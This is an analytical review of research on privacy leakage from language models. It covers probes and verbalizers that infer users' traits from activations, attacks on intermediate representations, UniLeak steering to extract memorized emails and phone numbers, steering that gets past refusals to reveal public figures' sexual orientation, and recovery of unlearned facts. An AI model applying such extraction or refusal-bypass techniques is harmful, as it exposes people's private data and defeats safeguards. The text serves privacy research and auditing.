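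The probes did slightly better than GPT-4, but they had the advantage of training on conversations that the same two models had written to the same instructions. They could therefore pick up those models' habits as well as real signs of age or class. The problem is clearest for education, which GPT-4 could not determine unless the conversation stated it, yet the probe was 96% accurate. The probe may have found cues that GPT-4 missed, or it may have learned how a language model writes when told to imitate someone with little schooling. A blind baseline trained on the same text would help distinguish these explanations.

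For their most accurate probes, Chen and colleagues added an unfinished sentence to each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and read the activation at its last token. The added sentence could prompt the model to infer a trait it might not otherwise have inferred. A second set of probes read the end of the user's message, without the extra sentence, and still reached 91% to 96% accuracy, so the trait information was available during ordinary use.

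Chen and colleagues showed through steering that the chatbot's estimates of a user's traits can affect its answers. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set its estimate of the user's socioeconomic status to low, it falsely said that no direct flights existed. The user could not have seen the estimate that caused this answer.

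Nineteen people then tried the dashboard while asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, its estimates of their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. But all 19 participants had university degrees, at least 17 were aged 18 to 34, and 11 were women, so a dashboard that called everybody an adult woman with a college education would have been right at least 82% of the time. The study is therefore better evidence of how people react to such estimates than of how well probes distinguish real users.

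Many participants liked seeing the estimates. They rated their wish to see them at 6.1 out of 7 on average, and eight were surprised that the estimates existed or were so accurate. Five found the experience uncomfortable, and seven worried about privacy, including three who feared that advertisers might use the information. One participant pointed out that without the dashboard, users would not know how much the chatbot had inferred. The dashboard turned the chatbot's existing estimates into labels that an operator could store or sell as easily as show to the user.

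There is better evidence that probes trained on synthetic conversations can work on real people's writing. *What Kind of User Are You* (2025) applied such probes to Reddit comments whose writers had reported their gender, and the probes predicted gender with 89.5% accuracy without further training. Some of those comments may have stated the writer's gender outright, so this does not show how well the probes infer it from subtler signs.

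### Wording that changes the estimate

*What gives you away*, an analysis posted in August 2026, examines which features of a message produce these estimates. It takes 48 neutral messages on subjects such as cooking, money and technical support, and changes one feature at a time, for instance by adding slang or removing punctuation, to make 520 pairs of messages. It then uses probes on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, to measure how far each edit moves the estimates of age, gender, education, socioeconomic status and mood.

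Adding an emoji shifted the gender estimate by an average of 0.62 logits (log-odds), more than any other edit. Random edits shifted it by 0.035. A neutral message scored 94% male, and a shift of 0.62 towards female would lower that to about 89%, so one emoji usually didn't change the predicted gender. It did flip the prediction in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. Emojis also flipped the predicted socioeconomic status in 25% of pairs.

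More complex grammar tended to raise the predicted education level, by around 17% with a single edit, while typos lowered it in 8% of cases. Luxury terms such as "five-star" changed the predicted socioeconomic status in 6 of 10 pairs, but budget terms such as "cheapest" did so in only 1 of 16. Using British spelling or expanding contractions had almost no effect on any trait.

A human reader would be unlikely to make some of the errors. A message from "a mum of three" scored about 50% male. "My husband and I" scored 97% male, higher than "My wife and I", apparently because any word for a man pushed the estimate toward male. These probes can therefore miss a trait that the user has strongly implied.

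The male default seems to come mostly from the model, with the probe perhaps adding some, although a reader of the analysis suggested that it came from the probe. After one neutral message, the model answered "male" 78% of the time when asked directly about the user's gender, while the probe predicted "male" 85% of the time. An operator who reads only the probe's output cannot tell the model's bias from the probe's.

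With new probes on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, all 31 of the main effects had the same direction as in the original model. The sizes of the effects varied more, and the effect of emojis on the gender estimate was less than half as strong in two of the three. There is less evidence here that the estimates change the model's answers. It comes from a single example, though one that fits Chen and colleagues' results. When a user asked how to stay calm during turbulence, adding an emoji changed the predicted gender to female and made the answer more reassuring. Steering the estimate back towards male removed the change in the answer.

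The main lesson for privacy is that removing names, ages and addresses from a message before it reaches a chatbot does not prevent the model from estimating the writer's traits. Tools that redact these details leave punctuation, emojis and sentence structure in place, and the model can still use them.

### What activations add to the text

Language models can infer traits from text without any access to activations. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues had GPT-4 guess traits such as location, income and sex from people's Reddit comments. Its first guess matched human annotators' labels about 85% of the time. The annotators had inferred those labels from the users' posts, so the labels may differ from the truth. *Language Models Model Us* concludes that users may not want models to routinely infer their gender, ethnicity or beliefs, whoever is using the model.

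Activations contain no information about a user beyond what is in the text and weights combined, but a probe can still help an observer when the model's output doesn't reveal what it has inferred. Choi and colleagues compared reading activations with asking the model directly, using PRISM, a collection of real conversations whose participants had filled in a survey about themselves. They trained a verbalizer, which they call a decoder, on synthetic examples covering dozens of user traits. For Llama-3.1-8B, the decoder identified the user's gender correctly in 61% of cases, compared with 56% for direct questioning.

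The gap was wider for the larger Llama-3.1-70B, where the decoder scored 47% and direct questions scored 26% or 6%, depending on their format. The direct-question scores are probably low more because the model avoids stating a gender than because it can't infer one, since random guessing between male and female would score about 50%. Choi and colleagues note that gender is a more controversial trait for a model to state, and direct questions often worked well for most other traits. Much of the decoder's advantage may therefore come from getting an answer where the model would avoid giving one. An observer who has the text could do the same by giving it to a model that answers such questions more readily, which would be a stronger baseline.

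The decoder also matched the 8B model's revealed belief about gender more often (73%) than it matched the user's own answer (61%). This suits Choi and colleagues, who want to expose the model's assumptions so that they can detect unwanted personalisation, but it would make the decoder less useful to someone who wants to profile users.

Activations can reveal more when the observer has only part of the text. In Choi and colleagues' training examples, the trait appeared in a system prompt, the instructions that an operator places before the user's message, but the decoder received activations only from the message. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the system prompt identifies the user as a woman and the message asks what might help with brain fog. The message does not mention gender, but attention carries that information into its activations.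 In a deployed product, the hidden text could be a customer profile or an earlier part of the conversation. An employee who is allowed to see the latest message and its activations, but not the profile, could still learn some of what the profile contains.

Huang and colleagues found that this information can still be recovered after heavy compression. Their system reduces each token's activation to 16 active concepts out of 32,768, and a decoder answers questions from those concepts alone. They trained the system on 78 traits and tested it on two others, gender and age. With enough training, it did about as well as a decoder that received the full activations. The concepts' labels did not reliably show what the concepts revealed about the user. In one example about a male user, the relevant concepts were labeled as references to the names "Jeff" and "Luis", which a reviewer looking for sensitive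 categories could easily overlook.

### Matching activations to a list of words

*Privacy Risks of Intermediate Representations* (Lyu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that, unlike the methods so far, needs no labelled examples. The attacker runs some of the model's layers in a distributed system, as in split inference, and sees the activations that pass through them. The attacker also queries the model to get the activations for each word on a list of sensitive words, then looks for the word that best matches some part of the user's prompt.

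A plain comparison fails because a few directions dominate all the activations at a given layer and make unrelated words look alike. Lyu and colleagues first remove these directions, with the number removed depending on the layer. Without this step, accuracy fell to between 10% and 15%, roughly what guessing among ten words would give. Lyu and colleagues also compare short runs of tokens, because a tokenizer may split a drug name such as amoxicillin into three pieces.

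With both steps, the attack picked the right drug from ten candidates in up to 99.7% of the medical records tested. It identified the reviewer's country in up to 98% of airline reviews. The most revealing layer varied with the data, so an operator could not make activations safe by always sharing them from a particular depth. In GPT-large, a 36-layer model, accuracy for drug names rose from 66% at layer 6 to 99.7% at layer 30, while accuracy for countries fell from 98% to 74%. In Qwen3-4B, accuracy for countries was 81% at layer 6, 23% at layer 18 and 83% at layer 30.

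Lyu and colleagues call this attribute inference, but the attribute it detects is a word already in the prompt. Anyone with the text could find that word by searching, so the attack adds risk only when the observer doesn't have the text. Such an observer might also be able to reconstruct the whole prompt by inversion. The attack is attractive because it needs no training data and no weights beyond the attacker's own layers.

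The tests also do not address whether the user takes any of the ten drugs. The attack always returns the best match, so it will name a drug even if the user mentions none of them. Even a correct match does not show that the user takes the drug, since the user could be a nurse or a worried parent. Lyu and colleagues tried one defence, adding random noise to the activations, and found no setting that stopped the attack while keeping the model useful.

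### What verbalizers say about users

A verbalizer learns to describe activations in general, so it needs no list of words. Karvonen and colleagues trained their Activation Oracles on about a million examples, which included questions about a model's system prompt, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that required the oracle to predict the words just before or after the activations it received. The prediction tasks need no labels, so any text can supply more of them. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took only 10 hours on one high-end graphics card.

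In one of Karvonen and colleagues' tests, the target models had been fine-tuned to answer every user as if the user were of one particular gender, and to deny knowing the user's gender. The oracle exposed this assumption more reliably than earlier interpretability tools did, but the result depended on training choices. An oracle trained only on system-prompt questions scored 91% at the best learning rate (which controls the size of each training step) and 65% at the second best. The test also shows that a trait represented in a model's activations can be wrong about the user, because these models would represent the same gender whoever was typing.

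The verbalizer in a natural language autoencoder first learns from another Claude model's summaries of short texts. Reinforcement learning then improves its descriptions, and by the end the activations rebuilt from them account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. This training rewards true statements about the user only to the extent that they help reconstruct the activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which a verbalizer seems to have accurately reported a model's mistaken inference about a user. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation it answered in Russian, and the verbalizer's descriptions of its activations presented the user as a native Russian speaker well before the reply began. The message mentioned vodka, but the references to Russian started before that word, and the model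 still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They traced the problem to training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. An observer who took the descriptions as facts about the user would have recorded the wrong nationality or first language.

Verbalizers also invent details that come from neither the user nor, as far as anyone can tell, the model. For a request to complete a rhyme about a carrot and a rabbit, one verbalizer's output included the false claim that the text contained the words "Wearing my white jacket". The researchers could check the text, but someone who had only the activations could not, and might add the jacket to a description of the user. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more often true, but recurrence does not prove any single claim.

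Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that made-up claims are harder to spot when a verbalizer answers questions, because the question suggests what a plausible answer would look like. For example, an investigator who asks whether a user is depressed has already introduced the idea of depression. Simple rewording also changed these verbalizers' scores by up to 10 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues add that their oracles often answer even when their confidence is low, because they aren't trained to express uncertainty.

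Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their verbalizer on real users' conversations to find out whether Claude Opus 4.6 represented ordinary use as a test. They compared test transcripts with internal coding sessions and with traffic from Claude.ai and Anthropic's API. The randomly selected conversations came from users who had opted in to having their data used for training. The researchers also included traffic flagged for harmful content or attempts to bypass safeguards, but their description of that traffic does not mention an opt-in.

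Anthropic took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each conversation and used a verbalizer to describe the activations in free text. An automated grader then searched the descriptions for signs that the model suspected a test. Anthropic reports such signs in fewer than 1% of the opted-in Claude.ai conversations. The purpose was to study the model, not to profile users, but the verbalizer describes whatever it finds in an activation, so some descriptions may well have included users' traits. People who agree to let a company train on their conversations may not expect this kind of analysis.

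### Reading activations or guessing

A verbalizer is a language model with general knowledge, so a correct answer does not prove that the verbalizer got it from the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with factual questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses. A verbalizer trained to answer questions about Llama-3.1-8B's activations was right 64% of the time on average, and so was an ordinary copy of Llama given the input text instead. With Ministral-8B, the text alone did better, at 68% against 61%. Li and colleagues also reconstructed the text from the activations and answered from the reconstruction, with similar accuracy on most of the questions. Success on such tests therefore shows only that the activations preserve the input.

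Li and colleagues' next experiment is closer to the privacy problem. They invented people with names, countries and favourite foods, and fine-tuned a target model on their biographies. The verbalizer had no access to these biographies, so it could get the facts only from the target's activations. When the facts fitted the stereotypes that go with a name, the verbalizer gave the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, so that names no longer predicted them, its accuracy fell to 3%. Its answers for the shuffled people matched the stereotypes better than they matched what the target model had learned.

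Li and colleagues also reversed the arrangement, training the verbalizer, but not the target model, on invented facts. The verbalizer then gave answers matching those facts in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the type of fact. Guessing explains part of this, as each type had ten or fewer possible answers. But the verbalizer could not have obtained the facts from the target model's activations, because the target model had not been trained on them. In a real investigation, an observer could mistake the verbalizer's associations with a name for evidence about the person who has it.

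Karvonen and colleagues' results show that the criticism does not apply equally to every verbalizer. They also invented people with shuffled facts, and gave the target model only a sentence introducing the person by name. Their oracles produced the correct fact about 14% of the time for open-weight models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, compared with about 5% for untrained open-weight models. Since stereotypes could not help, some information must have come from the activations. Yet the fine-tuned models answered correctly more than 80% of the time when asked an open-ended question directly. For these facts, the oracle added nothing to ordinary prompting, though it might help if a model had learned to withhold them.

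### False positives and their consequences

Most of these studies test traits that are common, or use data in which every category is about equally frequent. In deployment, an operator might look for something rarer, such as a particular illness. Suppose that 5% of users have it, and that a probe is 90% sensitive and 90% specific, meaning that it flags 90% of the people who have the illness and correctly passes over 90% of those who do not. Among 1,000 users, 50 have the illness and the probe flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 who do not have it. The share of flags that are correct is

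45 / (45 + 95) ≈ 32%

so about two in three of the flagged users are healthy. On a balanced test set, where half the users have the illness, 90% of the flags from the same probe would be correct. To reach 90% when only 5% have it, the probe would need a specificity of about 99.5%, or one false alarm for every 190 healthy users.

A probe this inaccurate can still be useful to someone who isn't harmed by its errors. Flagged users are more than six times as likely to have the illness as users in general, which could make the flags valuable to an advertiser. If an insurer or employer used them to make decisions about individuals, most of the people affected would be healthy. Flagged users who do have the illness would lose their privacy in either case, even though the observer could not be certain about any one of them.

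Testing a user repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm if a single flag is enough to mark them. If errors were independent, a healthy user who sent ten messages would have a 65% chance of at least one false flag. Errors are probably not independent, because a person's style changes little from one message to the next. Fewer people would then receive a false flag, but those who did would receive it repeatedly. This problem matters most if an operator runs a probe on all its live traffic.

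Errors can also be more common for some groups than others. Averaged over all turns, TalkTuner's estimates were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. The sample was small, but the male default in the August 2026 analysis is consistent with this gap. One woman got better answers after she set her gender to male, and said it saddened her that the best settings did not match who she was. A male participant kept receiving suggestions for dresses. The estimate of his gender was wrong, but it reflected how the chatbot was treating him.

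Users can correct such errors only if they can see them. Participants in the TalkTuner study could change an estimate and ask for a new answer, though one noted that a poor person might find it uncomfortable to set their own status to "low". In a product without a dashboard, the user sees only the answer and can't tell that a shorter itinerary or a missing flight resulted from a guess about their income. If the operator stores the estimate, people who never read the conversation can see the wrong estimate long after it ends. A false record of an illness may do as much damage as a true one, whether or not the law treats both as health data.

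## Drawing memorized personal data out of a model

The risk to training-data subjects comes from what a model has memorized. Researchers have extracted more personal data from models fine-tuned on real emails by steering activations than by prompting alone, in one case over a third more. The evidence is much weaker for ordinary people who appear in a general-purpose chatbot's training data, since many facts that seem to leak turn out to be guesses. Developers try to delete facts from trained models, but these facts can often still be recovered, with or without access to the model's internals.

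### Memorized facts, guesses and inventions

Suppose a model correctly gives Maria Keller's email address as her first and last names, joined by a dot, at Gmail. The model may have memorized the address from a web page, or it may have guessed it, as a stranger could, from the way people usually form such addresses. If the address is wrong, the model has invented something that only looks like her personal data, though it may belong to another Maria Keller. A reader who sees only the answer cannot tell these cases apart.

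Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, write that a model's correct answer about a person may come from a memorized record, an inference from the context, a combination of indirect clues in the training data, or the trait's frequency in the population. These origins are easier to tell apart when the fact is hard to guess. A correct gender proves very little, but a random guess at a full date of birth has less than a 1 in 35,000 chance of being right, so a model that gets many of them right has probably seen them in training.

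Researchers classify memorization by how the text can be drawn out. Memorization is discoverable if the model reproduces a passage when given the exact text that preceded it in training. It is extractable if someone without the training data can find a prompt that produces the passage. For example, a model might produce a doctor's home number when given the first half of the original web page, but never produce it for anyone who lacks that page. Extractable memorization is therefore closer to the practical risk, while discoverable memorization is close to a worst case. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds associative memorization, in which the prompt contains a person's name and the model supplies the address or phone number.

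The cleanest way to tell whether a model memorized a fact or guessed it is to train two models that differ only in whether their training data included the fact. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. One model in each pair was also trained on inserted texts, including biographies with nine attributes, such as a birthday and a random identifier. If only that model can produce the birthday, it must have learned it from the biography. Commercial models have no matching model trained without the fact.

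### One direction for personal data

In *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models*, Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues (2026) looked for a single direction in the residual stream that makes a model more likely to write personally identifiable information (PII), whatever the prompt. Their method, UniLeak, needs the model's weights but not its training data.

Subtracting the activations for contrasting prompts, the usual way to find a steering vector, is hard to do for personal data, which models rarely produce and which has no natural opposite. When Marchyok and colleagues tried a version of it on individual examples, nearly half of the vectors made the personal data less likely. They therefore had each model generate 200,000 texts, and used automatic tools to label the email addresses, phone numbers and names in them. They then adjusted a vector v to increase

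Σ log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens, v)

where the sum covers only the tokens xᵢ inside the labelled items, and p is the probability the model gives each one when v is added to its activations. A vector that does well on this measure makes personal data more likely across many unrelated texts. In the main tests, each layer had its own vector. The labels mark anything that looks like a phone number, whether or not it is real, so the method requires no true personal data to start from.

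Marchyok and colleagues tested UniLeak on GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B. They fine-tuned each model separately on two collections of real emails. The Enron collection has more than 500,000 emails from 150 people and became public after the investigation into the company. TREC has more than 174,000 emails between members of the World Wide Web Consortium. For each extraction method, they generated 200,000 texts and counted the distinct email addresses, phone numbers and names that also occurred in the training emails.

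Adding UniLeak to plain sampling, an existing method that starts from an empty text, increased the count in 15 of 18 cases. Adding it to Private Investigator, another existing method, which starts from single-token prompts optimised to bring out personal data, increased it in 12 of 18. The table shows the Private Investigator results, first without UniLeak and then with it.

| Model and emails | Email addresses | Phone numbers | Names |
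|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, TREC | 741 → 749 | 137 → 140 | 4,399 → 4,193 |
| GPT-Neo, Enron | 2,363 → 2,152 | 2,040 → 2,014 | 21,884 → 22,355 |
| Phi-2, TREC | 887 → 904 | 153 → 156 | 4,400 → 4,161 |
| Phi-2, Enron | 6,666 → 6,817 | 2,849 → 3,953 | 28,664 → 34,466 |
| Llama-3-8B, TREC | 3,840 → 273 | 901 → 981 | 8,071 → 7,419 |
| Llama-3-8B, Enron | 11,140 → 12,186 | 4,078 → 4,766 | 38,411 → 51,810 |

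UniLeak's largest gain was 13,399 more Enron names from Llama-3-8B, an increase of 35%. Every gain above 10% in the table came from the two larger models on the Enron emails. Many of the other gains, such as three more phone numbers on top of 137, are small enough that chance in the sampling could explain them. Some of the losses were severe. For example, Llama-3-8B produced only 273 of the TREC email addresses with UniLeak, compared with 3,840 without it.

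Steering can be useful to an attacker even if it extracts fewer records in total, because the attacker can run the model with and without it and pool the results. Its value then depends on how many new records it adds. For Phi-2 and the Enron emails, Private Investigator with UniLeak found 1,457 email addresses that no other method found. An audit that used only prompts would have missed the risk to the people at those addresses.

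It is less clear whether the direction acts on memory. Marchyok and colleagues compared the model's activations just before it wrote an extracted item with its activations at the same item in the training emails. For email addresses and phone numbers in Phi-2, the match was 1% to 54% closer with UniLeak than with plain sampling, which suggests that steering brings the model nearer to the state in which it learned the item. But they also varied the share of real training data among the labelled items used to learn the direction, and found no consistent effect. The best result came when only a quarter of the items were real. The direction may therefore encourage text that looks like personal data in general, some of which matches the training emails. The totals count only the items that match, and an attacker without the emails would have to separate those from the made-up ones.

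Names are the weakest evidence, because a model can write a common name without having memorized anyone. Marchyok and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-Neo with differential privacy, which limits how much a model can learn from any one record. This cut the number of TREC email addresses found by plain sampling from 716 to 25, but the number of names fell only from 4,017 to 3,376. Presumably the model would have written many of those names anyway, or the names appeared in so many emails that limiting what it learned from each one did not hide them. UniLeak's largest gain consists entirely of names, so the 39% increase in Enron phone numbers from Phi-2 is more worrying.

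### Subtracting the direction

If adding the direction increases leakage, subtracting it might protect people. Marchyok and colleagues tried this on GPT-Neo, and the number of leaked items fell in all 12 cases. With plain sampling, Enron names fell from 21,651 to 18,089 and TREC email addresses from 716 to 677. With Private Investigator, TREC phone numbers fell from 137 to 45. In the cases with the steepest drops, including one from 2,363 Enron email addresses to none, the text quality also collapsed, so these results are not evidence of a usable defence. In the other cases the text generally remained coherent.

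A large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model's recall, so a fall in leakage does not prove that the subtracted direction has a special connection with personal data. In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) suppressed individual features from feature dictionaries in three models fine-tuned on invented medical notes, covering 36 combinations of model, layer and type of data. Suppression appeared to work in 17 combinations by the usual measure, a lower probability for the correct data. It still appeared to work in only one after they compared each feature with a random direction of the same strength and checked how far the correct data dropped in the model's ranking of possible tokens. At one layer of Gemma-2-9B, all 20 random directions drawn from the dictionary suppressed names more strongly than the chosen feature.

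The results for subtracting UniLeak's direction are comparisons with the unaltered model, so they don't rule this possibility out. The increases from adding the direction are better evidence, because there is no obvious reason a random disturbance would make real phone numbers more common. Lee and colleagues also found that all three of their models showed clear signs of having memorized email addresses, but mostly not phone numbers or patient numbers. A defence that works for one type of data may therefore have had little to suppress in another.

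### Fine-tuning on the leaked emails

UniLeak tested models under conditions that were unusually favorable to extraction. GPT-Neo and Llama-3-8B were fine-tuned on the emails for four passes, and Phi-2 for one, immediately before the attack. Wei and colleagues found that memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the whole training corpus, so a model memorizes a password that appears once in a small corpus better than the same password in a large one. They also found that models can forget sensitive text that they see only early in training. These findings suggest that fine-tuning on a company's emails increases the risk of memorization, because the collection is small and the model sees it last.

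The Enron emails are part of the Pile, a public collection of training text, and most language models have already been trained on data about Enron's staff, according to *PII Jailbreaking in LLMs via Activation Steering Reveals Personal Information Leakage* (Nakka, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). The model may therefore have memorized some of the extracted records before the fine-tuning.

UniLeak is most relevant to organisations that fine-tune a model on their own correspondence and then release the weights. A hospital or law firm that did this would recreate the experiment fairly closely. The results give little indication of the risk to a person whose phone number appears on one web page among trillions of training tokens. The learned directions are also specific to each model, so an attacker can't simply apply one from a fine-tuned model to a different model.

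### Steering past a refusal

Developers train chatbots to refuse some questions about people, even when the model could answer. Steering can weaken this refusal. Nakka and colleagues tested this by asking about the sexual orientation of 863 public figures for whom that information was publicly available. Without steering, seven open models gave an answer for between 1.5% and 84% of the figures, depending on the model.

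They then steered three of the models on questions about people for whom the model had refused to answer, replied vaguely or said that it lacked the information. Llama2-7B disclosed an answer for 628 of 769 people (82%), Qwen2.5-7B for 289 of 301 (96%) and GLM-4-9B for 212 of 264 (80%). A disclosure means only that the model stated an orientation in at least one of 66 steering settings, so a model that gave opposite answers in different settings would also have counted as successful.

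Nakka and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the disclosures were true. It rated at least one response as factually correct for 505, 260 and 146 people respectively, or between 55% and 86% of the people whose information the models had first withheld. But GPT-4o-mini has its own gaps and biases, and an attacker would not know which of the 66 responses to believe. The researchers checked responses by hand only until they had confirmed ten people per model. Those cases, some of which also named a partner, show that steering can release true information, but they are too few to show how often it does.

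For public figures the added risk is modest, because a web search or a less cautious model may give the same answer. A model has probably memorized much less about private individuals, but steering may still make it answer questions about them. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) reports that models often gave default answers when they had no facts to draw on, including "bisexual" for sexual orientation. Refusals therefore also protect people from confident false statements about them, and steering removes that protection whether or not the model has memorized anything.

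### Facts that survive deletion

A developer can remove one person's data by retraining the whole model without it, but this is expensive. The cheaper options are model editing, which changes a few weights to replace a particular fact, and unlearning, which trains a finished model to stop producing chosen material. Both can stop the model from revealing the data while leaving traces of it inside the model.

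In an early test, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, edited facts out of GPT-J, an open model, and then looked for them in its middle layers. They used the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activation into token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. A deleted answer often became likely partway through the model and then unlikely again before the last layer. An attacker who collected 20 candidates this way had the right answer among them 38% of the time, and up to 89% with another editing method and set of questions. Rephrasing the question, which requires no internal access, recovered the answer 29% of the time, so internal access added only about nine percentage points in the main test.

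Patil and colleagues allowed 20 candidates because an attacker may be able to check several, and because a person whose phone number is on a list of 20 would hardly consider it deleted. They tested public facts with one-token answers, such as country names, which can sometimes be guessed by chance in 20 attempts. Guessing a phone number that way is practically impossible, so recovering one would be stronger evidence that the model had memorized it. Their best defence also removed the answer from the middle layers and lowered the success rate from 38% to 2.4%, but rephrasing the prompt still recovered the answer 28% of the time.

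Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, explain mathematically how a model can hide a fact without losing it. The last step of a language model multiplies the final activation by a matrix W to give each token a score, then converts the scores to probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so information stored along a direction that changes all the scores equally never affects the output. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens and W = [[1, 2], [3, 2]], the activation (1, 0) gives scores of 1 and 3, while (1, 5) gives 11 and 13. The gap is 2 in both cases, so the second token has a probability of about 88% either way. The second number in the activation could therefore record a person's home town without changing the output.

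This argument shows that hidden storage is possible, but not that unlearning causes it. To test this, Reisizadeh and colleagues applied several unlearning methods to models that had learned facts about invented authors or recent news. At each layer, they trained a small decoder on 80% of the questions to write out the forgotten answers, then tested it on the other 20%. In one example, three unlearned models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but the decoders recovered the correct year, 2005, from a layer near the end of each model. On news articles, several models output almost none of the original wording, while the decoders recovered a substantial part of it.

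A decoder trained on most of the deleted material may produce some answers from what it learned in training rather than from the model. The invented authors had about 20 questions each, so what the decoder learned from one question about an author could help it answer another. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) points out that a probe's accuracy after unlearning is meaningful only against a null baseline. A suitable baseline here would be the same decoder trained on a model that never saw the facts. The method also suits an auditor better than an attacker, because an attacker would need to have most of the deleted facts already.

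Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose PARS, an unlearning method that trains the model against such decoders. It helped only partly. After a short period of retraining on some of the deleted news, the score for verbatim recall rose to 26.8 out of 100 with PARS and to 39.5 with the next-best method. When they sampled 64 answers to each question about the invented authors, the leakage score was 73.7 with PARS, down from 84.3 before any unlearning. Another unlearned model scored 96.7, higher than the original, so this measure probably counts some wrong answers as leaks. Even so, the results suggest that repeated questioning can recover much of the material without access to activations.

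Other work finds that prompts alone can recover supposedly forgotten knowledge. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) did this by emphasising certain words in the question, which worked about twice as often as sampling many answers. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) found that 77% to 87% of models trained to suppress particular phrasings still held the facts under paraphrases that the training had not covered. A developer who checks a deletion only with the original question could easily approve a model that still gives the information when the question is reworded.

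Deleting someone's data from a model can draw attention to that person. Some unlearning methods teach the model to refuse questions about the deleted subject, and an unusual refusal is a clue that the subject was deleted. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) used such clues to identify the removed subjects with 100% accuracy and reconstruct up to 95% of the forgotten questions. They had only black-box access and the data that the developer had kept. An attacker could therefore identify people who asked a company to erase information about them, such as an old scandal.

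### How much apparent leakage is memorization

Most extraction studies treat a correct phone number or email address as a memorized one. Luo and colleagues tested this assumption in 32 languages, using three models with up to 13 billion parameters and public training data. They measured how much of the answer the prompt already contained:

overlap = length of the longest string shared by the prompt and the answer ÷ length of the answer

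If the prompt includes a fax number that shares its first nine digits with a ten-digit phone number, the overlap is 0.9. A model can complete the phone number by copying the fax number and changing the last digit.

When Luo and colleagues gave the largest model the exact text that preceded each item in training, it reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. For phone numbers, the figures were 0.85 and 0.18. The model recovered almost nothing from prompts with an overlap below 0.5. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number or an extension that differed by one or two digits.

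Prompts that gave a person's name worked even less often, about 0.06% of the time for email addresses and less than 0.01% for phone numbers. About 80% of the recovered email addresses were at Gmail, and most followed the usual pattern of a first and last name. The models could also reconstruct addresses that were never in their training data if the prompt gave strong enough clues, which is hard to explain by memorization.

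When asked for lists of contact details without any clues, the largest model generated 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers, in each case about 0.3% of the total it produced. Luo and colleagues consider this negligible. A real number among hundreds of invented ones, with no reliable link to its owner, exposes little, although 2,074 numbers could still be used to reach many people. Membership tests on texts containing email addresses also did little better than guessing.

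Even when the overlap test shows that a correct answer is weak evidence of memorization, the model may still have memorized it. For example, a model might have stored Maria Keller's address even though it could also have guessed it. Excluding such cases gives a cautious estimate of memorization. It also fits the idea of added risk, since an attacker could have made the same guess without the model.

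Luo and colleagues used only black-box methods and did not study fine-tuned models, so their results don't contradict UniLeak's. They do suggest checking how many of UniLeak's extra email addresses could be derived from names. Company addresses often follow a fixed pattern, and a model that has learned the pattern can turn any employee's name into a correct address. If most of the extra addresses are of this kind, the totals overstate how much UniLeak reveals. Phone numbers cannot be derived from names, so the gains there are harder to dismiss.

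### What models associate with a name

Most people will never use steering vectors to test a model for their data, but they may want to know what a chatbot would say about them. Staufer and Morehouse built a tool to check this and used it on eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Grok-3. The tool queries a model about 50 traits, in several wordings, and measures how consistently it gives the same answer. Most models were clearly more consistent about 100 famous people than about 100 invented names. The larger models often gave the famous people's religion, political party and sexual orientation correctly, without any steering.

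Consistent answers were not always accurate. Many models repeatedly gave "ambidextrous" for a person's handedness and "+1", the dialling code for the United States and Canada, as a phone number. An audit that reported only a model's confidence could convince people that the model had memorized facts about them when it was giving everyone the same answer.

Staufer and Morehouse then had 303 residents of the European Union try the tool with GPT-4o. It was right at least 60% of the time for 11 of the 50 traits, including gender (94%), sexual orientation (83%), native language (78%) and eye colour (74%). The average accuracy across all the traits participants chose was 45%. Names explain some of this accuracy, as participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background reported an accuracy of 50%, compared with 28% for the others.

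Staufer and Morehouse's accuracy figures probably overstate what a stranger could learn from GPT-4o with only a person's name, because their tool gave the model part of the answer. Participants entered the true answer, and the tool gave the model its first two letters to complete, mixed in with 20 random pairs of letters. A model asked to finish "eye colour is bl" will probably write "blue" whoever the person is, whereas most random pairs do not begin any eye colour. This clue could also explain why GPT-4o did well on less common traits such as blue eyes, which Staufer and Morehouse take as evidence that it was not just guessing the most common answer. Luo and colleagues warn about the same kind of clue. The tool corrects for it by comparing each answer with one for an unnamed person, but this may not remove the whole effect.

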